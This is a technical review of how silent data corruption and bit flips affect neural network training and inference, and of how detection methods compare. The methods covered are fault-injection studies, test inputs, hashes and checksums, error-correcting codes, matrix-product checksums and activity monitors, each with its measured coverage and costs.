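Most studies of hardware faults inject simulated errors. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues at Harvard and Amazon instead used 15 machines that had failed a cloud platform's tests because of silent corruption. They paired each faulty machine with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. They used a compiler to fix the order of all instructions and confirmed that healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference between the two machines in a pair came from the fault.

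In the first experiment, the researchers compared the two machines' values after the attention and feed-forward calculations, the two main parts of every layer. They then overwrote the faulty machine's values with the correct ones so that errors could not build up. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the attention outputs in the forward pass were wrong. On another, the only errors were in one kind of calculation, where about one value in 135 trillion was wrong. Three of the 15 machines made no errors.

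In the second experiment, the researchers corrected the weights only at the end of each training step. All 15 machines produced wrong gradients at some point, including the three that had seemed healthy. Ma and colleagues suggest that the constant comparisons in the first experiment made faults rarer by keeping the chips less busy. One machine made errors only occasionally over 4,000 steps in the first experiment but at every step in the second. The second experiment also used a model with twice as many layers, so the difference in load may not fully explain the increase. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar effect at ByteDance, where adding monitoring code to a calculation lowered the error rate on two defective GPUs.

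The wrong gradients were usually close to the right ones, with an error at most 5.1% as large as the true gradient. When the researchers let errors build up during training from scratch, the loss stayed almost identical to that of the healthy machines, but the weights drifted away from the healthy model's. One machine produced exactly the right weights for 450 steps before drifting. The weights drifted at similar speeds on most machines, regardless of how often errors occurred. This suggests that a small error is enough to start the drift, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how far the weights move apart.

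A different path need not be a worse one. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an existing language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. For three of the sets, the table gives the share of test questions on which the resulting model's answer differed from that of the model trained on a healthy machine:

| Training run | CosmosQA | MathQA | OpenbookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy machine, different order of examples | 6.7% | 56.8% | 18.7% |
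| Faulty machine 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faulty machine 5 | 0% | 34.9% | 14.1% |
| Faulty machine 6 | 100% | 36.8% | 16.3% |
| Faulty machine 7 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

With one exception, the faults changed fewer answers than shuffling the training examples did, and accuracy barely fell. The exception was machine 6, where the loss jumped near the end of training on CosmosQA and the final model got every test question wrong. The loss also jumped on some other machines, but early enough for the models to recover.

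Comparing answers on CosmosQA would have caught machine 7 but not machine 5, while comparing them on MathQA would have done the opposite. Comparing the weights bit for bit might have caught both, since models with slightly different weights can give the same answers.

All 15 machines had already failed the platform's own tests, one of which is a short training run with stored reference results. The sample therefore contains no fault that those tests always miss. Some of the machines had passed at first and failed only after customers had trained on them, so a few customers may have used hardware that was already going bad.

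### Injected faults and recomputation

Altenbernd and colleagues wanted to stop such errors from damaging a model. They trained Llama-type models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights on a single NVIDIA L40S GPU and imitated an intermittent fault in its matrix-multiplication circuits. Their program flipped a bit in one input of a chosen instruction just before the instruction ran and restored the bit just afterwards, so the error affected the calculation without staying in memory.

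The same flip did much more harm in the backward pass than in the forward pass. Some flips in the backward pass raised the overall size of the gradient from about 2 to between 100 and 10^19, and occasionally to infinity. Training programs usually guard against large gradients with clipping, which scales any gradient above a limit down to that limit. Clipping prevented most of the damage, but it fails when the gradient is infinite. The scale factor is then the limit divided by infinity, which is zero, so the whole gradient is lost. In a run on thousands of GPUs, one faulty chip could therefore waste a step of work by all of them.

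The loss depended heavily on how often the fault occurred. After 1,000 steps, the smallest model had a loss of 4.30 without faults and 7.38 with a fault in every step. The loss was 4.77 with a fault in one step out of ten, 4.33 with one in a hundred, and 4.30 again with one in a thousand.

To detect harmful errors, the team monitors how much the optimiser changes the weights. For each group of weights, the program computes the root mean square of the changes, and R_t is the largest of these values at step t. It then measures two jumps from the previous step, the change ΔR_t in either direction and the rise ΔG_t in the size of the gradient before clipping. The program raises an alarm if

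ΔR_t > μ / (α · √ΔG_t)

where μ is the average ΔR_t early in training and α sets the sensitivity. The team chose α = 0.05. If the gradient's size rises by 1, ΔR_t must exceed 20 times its usual value to raise an alarm, but if it rises by 100, twice the usual value is enough. An infinite or "not a number" gradient always raises an alarm. The program then recomputes the step from the same data and the same weights.

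The team trained each model for 10,000 steps, with a fault about once every 100 steps that lasted for one to five steps. These are the final losses, averaged over several runs:

| | 60 million | 350 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| Faults | 3.61 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| Faults with recomputation | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |

Without the detector, the faults set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. Recomputation removed the damage, and monitoring slowed training by at most about 1%. The detector raised no false alarms in the runs without faults.

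Two test conditions favoured the method. The team put the faults in the two calculations where they did the most damage, although it avoided the highest exponent bits, whose flips are more likely to produce "not a number". It also switched the faults off during recomputation. A real defect might give the same wrong result twice, and the program would then accept it. Altenbernd and colleagues expect the second result to differ because a GPU usually assigns work to its circuits differently each time. But ByteDance fixes which part of the chip handles which rows in some calculations to make its training repeatable. Recomputing the step on another GPU would be safer.

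Most of the errors on the Amazon machines would also have been too small for this detector. A 5% error in the gradient can change its size by at most 5%, while the Berlin faults often changed it by a factor of 50 or more. Missing them may be acceptable, because errors of that size rarely worsened the loss. Still, *TrainSDC* warns that the largest immediate error is not always the most harmful, since some errors fade while others bias all later updates.

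### Why repeating a test may not help

A tester who suspects an intermittent fault will run the test many times. As with random inputs, the chance that n runs all miss the fault is (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that one run exposes it. If p is 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 29,956 runs for a 95% chance of detection. That takes 50 minutes at a tenth of a second per run, or 104 days at one run every five minutes. For the rarest fault in the ByteDance study, at one in 100 million, the same chance of detection takes about 300 million runs.

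The formula holds only if each run has the same chance of exposing the fault, regardless of the other runs. Real faults often break this condition. Suppose a chip miscalculates only when it is hot, which is 1% of the time, and that a hot chip fails the test in 1% of runs. On average, one run in 10,000 fails. But if the tester does all 30,000 runs in one session while the chip is cool, none of them can fail. If the chip is in state c for a fraction q_c of the time and fails with probability p_c in that state, a session of n runs in a single state misses the fault with probability

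Σ_c q_c · (1 − p_c)^n

In the example, the chance of a miss is 0.99 + 0.01 · 0.99^n, which never falls below 99%, however large n is. Spreading the 30,000 runs over random times would bring it back down to 5%. Heating the chip first would cut the number of runs needed to 299.

Repeating a test helps only if something relevant changes between runs, such as the input, the temperature, the load or the circuit that does the work. Suppose a defect affects one in 10,000 possible test inputs and always gives the same wrong result for each affected input. Running 30,000 different inputs has a 95% chance of finding the defect. Running ten fixed inputs 3,000 times each takes just as long but has only a 0.1% chance, the same as running each of them once.

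This seriously limits the small test sets described so far. A set of ten images or a single prompt gives the chip the same numbers every time, and a short run on an otherwise idle chip barely warms it. Such a test can still detect a circuit that fails on common values under all conditions, possibly on the first run. With little extra work, a tester can improve the odds of catching other faults by keeping a large pool of inputs with stored references, drawing a few at random each time, and running them while the chip is under full load.

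### Does a fleet accumulate coverage?

A company with a million machines can argue that its constant short tests, run at every temperature and load, add up to thorough testing. Meta's experience partly supports this. According to Data Center Knowledge, the short tests Meta runs during normal work find 70% of the fleet's silent corruptions within 15 days, while the rest need the longer maintenance tests.

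If every defective machine had the same chance of failing each short test, another 15 days of testing would find 70% of the remaining 30%, and fewer than 3% would be left after 45 days in total. Longer tests are still needed, which suggests that the short ones have little or no chance of exposing some faults, however often they run. The short tests' true share is also lower than 70%, because the total includes only corruptions that Meta found by some method.

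Passing a test on one machine is no evidence about whether another is defective, so each machine needs its own 30,000 runs. Suppose 1,000 of a million machines are defective and each of those fails a short test once in 10,000 runs. Running the test once on every machine takes a million runs but finds only 0.1 defective machines on average.

Engineers can use what they learn from one faulty chip to find others. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a processor whose wrong calculations caused rows to go missing from a database. The fault occurred only with certain data, and engineers had great difficulty finding it until they wrote a small program that reproduced it. After they added this program to the regular tests, it found more defective machines. Adding a test for each diagnosed fault can therefore make a test set much better, at least at detecting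 defects that occur in more than one chip.

A machine that goes bad the day after a maintenance test may stay in use for up to 60 days before the next one, longer than the 54-day period when Llama 3's six incidents occurred. Ma and colleagues note that a cloud company can run its full tests only when no customer is using the machine, and a large training run can occupy machines for months.

ByteDance now uses the training job itself as the test. When something looks wrong, its SDCHunter system goes back to the last saved state and splits the cluster into two groups that train on identical data. It compares hashes of their results at a few points in the network, which adds 3% to the running time, and then checks every intermediate tensor in the part where the groups differ. Zheng and colleagues report that the system has dealt with 40 incidents and cut diagnosis from days to under an hour.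 They decided against using a smaller model for the diagnosis because it would not reproduce the calculations and input values that trigger rare faults.

SDCHunter starts only after an anomaly, but one of the Amazon machines made errors throughout training without visibly changing the loss. Detecting such a machine requires running a test with known answers before any sign of trouble. The cloud platform's short training run with stored results is a compromise, since it puts the chip under a realistic load but takes much less time than real training. Ma and colleagues do not report how many of the 15 faulty machines this test caught.

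## Checksums, error-correcting codes and activity monitors compared with test inputs

A checksum is computed from the stored weights, so unlike a test input, it can reveal a wrong weight that changes no output. Other checks run on each calculation while the chip is serving real users, so they can catch arithmetic errors too rare to show up in a short test.

### Adding up the weights

The simplest checksum is a plain sum. Suppose four 8-bit weights are 12, −7, 30 and 5. The operator stores their sum, 40, in a safe place. If a flip in the top bit turns 5 into −123, the sum becomes −88 and the check fails. Any single flip changes one weight by a power of two, so it always changes the sum. The check therefore detects the flip even if no input uses that weight.

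Two flips can cancel each other out in a sum. If the top bit of −7 flips as well, that weight becomes 121, and 12 + 121 + 30 − 123 is 40 again. A hash mixes the bits more thoroughly, so changes to different weights are less likely to cancel. With a good 32-bit hash, an accidental change has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of going unnoticed.

Computing a hash requires reading every weight. A model with eight billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes, which a memory delivering 2 terabytes per second can supply in 8 milliseconds. Generating one token also requires reading nearly all the weights, so computing a hash could in principle take little longer than generating one token. In practice, the program may compute the hash more slowly than the memory supplies the data.

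Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, considered standard codes such as MD5 too costly to compute while a network runs. They add up the weights in small groups and keep only two bits of each sum M:

⌊M/128⌋ mod 2 and ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For the sum of 40, both bits are 0. After the flip to −88, both are 1. A flip in a top bit always changes M by 128, so it always changes the first of these bits. A flip in the next bit down changes M by 64, which takes it past a multiple of 128 only half the time. For the lowest bit, the chance is one in 128. Averaged over all eight positions, the two bits would catch only about a quarter of random flips, though most of the missed ones would be small.

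Li and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to stop the attack of Rakin and colleagues, which mostly flips top bits. In 100 simulated ten-flip attacks on ResNet-18, 913 of the 1,000 flips were in top bits. The check detected an average of 9.6 of the ten flips per attack, as expected if the other 87 flips were mostly in the next bit down.

To make cancellation harder to arrange, the program uses a secret key to choose which weights to negate before adding them, and it builds each group from weights that are far apart in memory. The chip checks each group as it loads the weights, before using them. In a simulation, the checks added less than 1% to the running time, and the stored bits for ResNet-18 took up 5.6 kilobytes. When a group fails, the program sets all its weights to zero. After ten flips cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.18%, zeroing the failed groups brought it back to 66.3% with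 groups of 128 weights and 60.7% with groups of 512.

### Error-correcting codes

A memory can repair errors by storing every bit three times, with 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, and returning the majority value. If one copy of a stored 0 flips, the memory reads 010 and correctly returns 0. If two copies flip, it reads 011 and returns 1 without raising an alarm. If the memory used the three copies only to detect errors, it would detect both of these cases and miss only a flip of all three copies.

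Practical codes need fewer extra bits because each check bit covers many data bits. A common memory code adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. It corrects any single flip and detects any two, but three flips can look like one flip somewhere else, which causes the memory to change a correct bit.

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, measured how often such repairs go wrong. They divide a network's 8-bit weights into blocks of 16 and use 14 check bits per block to protect the upper seven bits of each weight. Used only for detection, this code detects any one to four flips in a block but can miss five or more. Used for repair, it corrects one or two flips, but with three flips it altered the wrong bits in 47% of blocks without reporting an error.

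The size of the code explains this figure. Fourteen check bits can give 16,384 patterns of passes and failures, and 8,001 of them can result from one or two flips. If a larger error produces a pattern at random, it has a 49% chance of looking like a repairable one and only a 1 in 16,384 chance of matching the pattern of an undamaged block and escaping detection.

For this reason, the team's hardware only detects errors and leaves repair to software. Storing 14 check bits separately for each block would increase storage by 10.94%, so the team writes them over the lowest bits of 14 of the block's 16 weights. This changes each of those weights by at most one step, and it did not change accuracy on 1,000 images. A small circuit checks the weights as they move from memory to the multipliers. It increased the area of the team's chip design by 0.41% and caused no delay.

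The team also tried a sum-based check. It adds the 16 weights with a secret pattern of plus and minus signs, rounds the total to the nearest multiple of 64, and records whether that multiple is odd or even. The researchers tested both checks on a small CIFAR-10 network with 140,384 weights, flipping one bit in each of its 8,774 blocks and repeating this for every bit position:

| Flipped bit | Detected by the code | Detected by the sum |
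|---|---|---|
| Sign (top) bit | 100% | 0% |
| Bit 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Bit 5 | 100% | 50.4% |
| Bit 4 | 100% | 23.4% |
| Bit 3 | 100% | 11.3% |
| Bit 2 | 100% | 6.1% |
| Bit 1 | 100% | 2.9% |
| Bit 0 (lowest) | 100% | 1.4% |

The sum misses every sign flip because the flip shifts the total by 128, or two steps of 64, which doesn't change whether the multiple of 64 is odd or even. The sign bit is the most harmful bit to miss in an 8-bit weight. The detection rate halves with each lower bit for the same reason as in the 2021 checksum.

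The test that gave the code 100% for the lowest bit must have left out the lowest bits of two weights in each block. These bits hold no check bit and belong to no protected group, so the code cannot detect a flip in them. Such a flip changes the weight by a single step, so the gap matters little.

The repair software uses a different code, which protects the upper bits of only the most fragile layers. Rahaman and colleagues tested it on ten image networks with 3.5 to 85.8 million weights and ten language models with 82 million to 13 billion. They report accuracy within about one percentage point of normal even at an extreme error rate, with 12% of the bits wrong. This claim is too broad. The language models were tested only at error rates up to 8%, and at 6% the score of Qwen2.5-7B on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.9% to 51.9%. They attribute the drop to storing some check bits in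 the damaged layers. Most of the image tests also assumed that the layers holding the check bits had no errors. When those layers had errors too, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.3% at the 12% rate.

A code that protects memory cannot detect a wrong calculation. If a defective multiplier produces a wrong number, the memory computes valid check bits for it, and every later check passes.

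### Checking a matrix product by its sums

Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and a program can check a product without recomputing it. If matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The program can also work out the product's row sums by adding up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those two numbers. The results are 1·11 + 2·15 = 41 and 3·11 + 4·15 = 93. For the column sums, it adds up the columns of A, which gives 4 and 6, and multiplies these by B to get 62 and 72.

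Now suppose a fault flips one bit of the 22 and turns it into 30:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row sum | Expected row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | **30** | **49** | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 | 93 |
| Column sum | 62 | **80** | | |
| Expected column sum | 62 | 72 | | |

The sums of the first row and the second column are both too large by 8. The wrong entry is where they cross, and subtracting 8 corrects it.

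Multiplying two n by n matrices takes n³ multiplications, and the two checks take 2n². At n = 4,096, the checks add one multiplication for every 2,048, or about 0.05%. The percentage increase in running time may be larger, because the program also has to do the additions and read the data for them.

The check needs no stored answers and works on any input a user sends. If a chip makes an error once in 100 million runs, the check is active when the error occurs, whereas a fixed test would almost certainly run at another time.

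A checksum can miss a weight that was corrupted before the calculation starts. Suppose the 8 in B has already become 0. The product is then wrong, but if the program computes the row sums of B from the corrupted matrix, the expected and actual sums agree. The operator can prevent this by storing B's row sums, 11 and 15, while the weights are known to be sound. The expected row sums of the product are then still 41 and 93, but the faulty product gives 25 and 61.

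Errors within the product can also cancel. Adding 8 to the 19 and the 50 while subtracting 8 from the 22 and the 43 leaves all four sums unchanged. Independent errors would be very unlikely to cancel this way, but the tensor-core defects that Tyagi and colleagues simulated corrupt the same bit in a whole patch of results, and the errors can have matching sizes.

Floating-point rounding can make the two checksum calculations differ even without a fault, so the program needs a tolerance and misses errors smaller than that. The check also doesn't cover steps other than matrix products, such as ReLU and normalisation.

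### Watching the network's activity

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) looks for abnormal activity instead of checking each result. Counters inside the chip record statistics for each layer, such as the average and spread of its activations and the share that are zero. A small trained classifier compares these with statistics from healthy runs to detect whether the weights have changed. This works on ordinary inputs, so the operator needs no test set after the initial setup.

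For 32-bit floating-point weights, the results depend strongly on which bit flips:

| Flipped bits | Detection accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Fraction | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

These accuracies differ from fault coverage. The three figures in each row add up to roughly 100%, so the accuracy is probably the share of all runs, healthy and faulty, that the classifier judged correctly. If half the runs were healthy, guessing would give 50% accuracy, and false negatives in 15–20% of all runs would mean that the monitor missed 30–40% of the fraction flips. The researchers don't name the network they used for these figures.

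In another experiment, they flipped between one and eight random bits in two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ViT-B, with 200 trials for each setting. Accuracy was 91.3% for a single flip and 97.4% for eight. The single-flip result is surprisingly high, since the rates by bit position would predict about 79%, given that 72% of random flips in a 32-bit weight land in the fraction. The experiments may have used different networks or number formats.

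The false-alarm rate with one flip was 4.2%. If that rate applies to each image, a camera system that classifies 30 images a second would raise more than one false alarm a second. An operator could wait for several alarms in a row, but would then react more slowly and might miss a fault that affects only one run.

Rahaman and colleagues also tested the monitor on several other image networks and three language models, mostly with many flips at once. The monitor's accuracy reached 98% on the image networks and ranged from 74% to 95% on the language models. It was lowest on BERT-Large, even though 200 flips had reduced that model's accuracy on a question-answering task from 91% to 1.25%, a drop that ordinary test questions would have exposed immediately.

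The monitor would add about 10% to the running time, or about 6% with only 20 counters. But these overheads are for a tiny neural network designed to fit on the chip, while the accuracies come from a larger group of classifiers running in software on a GPU. The team has not shown that the tiny network is as accurate.

### Comparing probabilities in CLIP

Researchers working on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with descriptions, have tried to improve test inputs instead of replacing them. They object that a self-test like that of Meng and colleagues detects only errors that change the predicted label of a stored picture, so good coverage would require many pictures.

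They propose comparing the probabilities of all the classes with the stored values and treating any difference as a fault. To choose the test images, they ran 1,200 CIFAR-10 images through a 16-bit version of CLIP under each of 1,000 single bit flips and recorded which flips changed each image's probabilities. All but five of the flips changed the probabilities for at least one image. They ranked the images by the number of flips that changed their probabilities and kept the top ten.

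Ten images detected over 95% of new bit flips, and five detected over 93%. When the researchers chose and compared images by label, as in the earlier self-test, they detected less than 20%. The flips that the new method missed changed no predictions in their experiments.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier method, which Meng and colleagues designed to detect a loss of accuracy from many flips. In the CLIP experiments, a single flip changed a given picture's label less than 5% of the time. But the new method also found more of the flips that did change predictions, and needed only three or four images to find most of them.

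The choice of images also mattered. Ten random ones detected less than 60%, perhaps partly because rounding hides small changes when CLIP is almost certain of a class. The researchers also tried a greedy search like that of Moussa and colleagues, which did slightly worse on new flips. A greedy search may pick an image just because it catches a few unusual flips on the list, whereas images that each react to many flips give the test several chances to catch an unfamiliar one.

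Running ten test images for every 10,000 ordinary ones adds 0.1% to the computation. The researchers do not report false alarms. The method counts any difference as a fault, so it needs repeatable arithmetic, as does comparing the output for a fixed prompt bit for bit.

They also use the test images for repair. They replace each weight's lowest fraction bit with a parity bit, which makes the number of ones in the weight even. After a flip, the parity check identifies the damaged weight but not the damaged bit, so the program flips the weight's 16 bits one at a time until a test image gives its stored probabilities again. This repaired every flip that the images had detected. But the parity check already detects any single-bit flip, so the images are needed here only to identify the bit. An operator with an undamaged copy of the weights could reload the damaged weight instead.

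### Finding the fault after an alarm

Most of these checks detect a fault without locating it. *BitFlipScope* describes two ways to find the damaged part of a language model. The first requires an undamaged copy. The program runs both models on the same text and finds the first block where their internal values differ. It then compares hashes of the weight arrays in that part of the model, and finally compares the individual weights in any array whose hash differs.

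When there is no undamaged copy of the model, the program slightly increases or decreases each block's contribution and measures the effect on the model's prediction error. Strengthening a damaged block raises the error sharply, and weakening it lowers the error. This took 256 passes over a set of test questions, though 64 would probably have been enough.

The researchers damaged four blocks in each of two Llama models, one at a time, and both methods identified the damaged block in every case. Switching off the damaged block in the smaller model raised its accuracy from 3.2% to 51%, compared with 61% before the flip. The researchers chose flips that do serious harm, so a subtle fault would be harder to locate without an undamaged copy. An operator who stored a hash of each weight array beforehand can find the damaged array by recomputing the hashes, however small the change.

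### Which check suits which fault

A hash or an error-correcting code is generally better than test inputs for detecting corrupted weights if the operator can read the memory. Both detect flips in low-order bits that rounding would hide in the output of a test input, and neither depends on repeatable arithmetic. Test inputs are more useful to someone who can see only the network's outputs. They also exercise the arithmetic circuits, which a hash of the weights cannot check. For rare arithmetic errors, however, the row and column sums work better because they cover every product.

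In the table, a one-off fault is a single wrong calculation that leaves the weights unchanged, and "unknown" stands for a missing measurement.

| Check | Wrong stored weight | Arithmetic fault | One-off fault between tests | Access needed | Running cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images, labels compared | Under 20% of single flips in CLIP | Only if the test triggers it; rate unknown | Missed | Labels | 0.1% more work with 10 images per 10,000 | Unknown |
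| Test images, probabilities compared | Over 95% of single flips in CLIP | Only if the test triggers it; rate unknown | Missed | Probabilities | 0.1% more work with 10 images per 10,000 | Unknown |
| Fixed 200-token prompt, exact comparison | 91% to 99.8% of single flips | Only if the test triggers it; rate unknown | Missed | Internal tensor | About 1% to 8% more time | Unknown |
| Hash of all weights | Practically any change | Missed | Missed | Stored weights | Unknown | None expected; rate unknown |
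| Two-bit checksums | 96% of flips in one type of attack | Missed | Missed | Weights as the chip loads them | Under 1% more time, simulated | Unknown |
| Error-correcting code used for detection | Any one to four flips in a protected block | Missed | Missed | Chip or memory design | 0.41% more chip area, or 10.94% more storage with separate check bits | None in 100 healthy runs |
| Row and column sums | Only with sums stored in advance; rate unknown | Errors in matrix products above the tolerance; rate unknown | Covered if it occurs in a matrix product; rate unknown | Program that multiplies the matrices | Two extra multiplications per n; added time unknown | Unknown |
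| Activity monitor | 91% accuracy for single flips in two image networks | Unknown | Unknown | Activations inside the chip | About 10% more time | 4.2% in the single-flip test |
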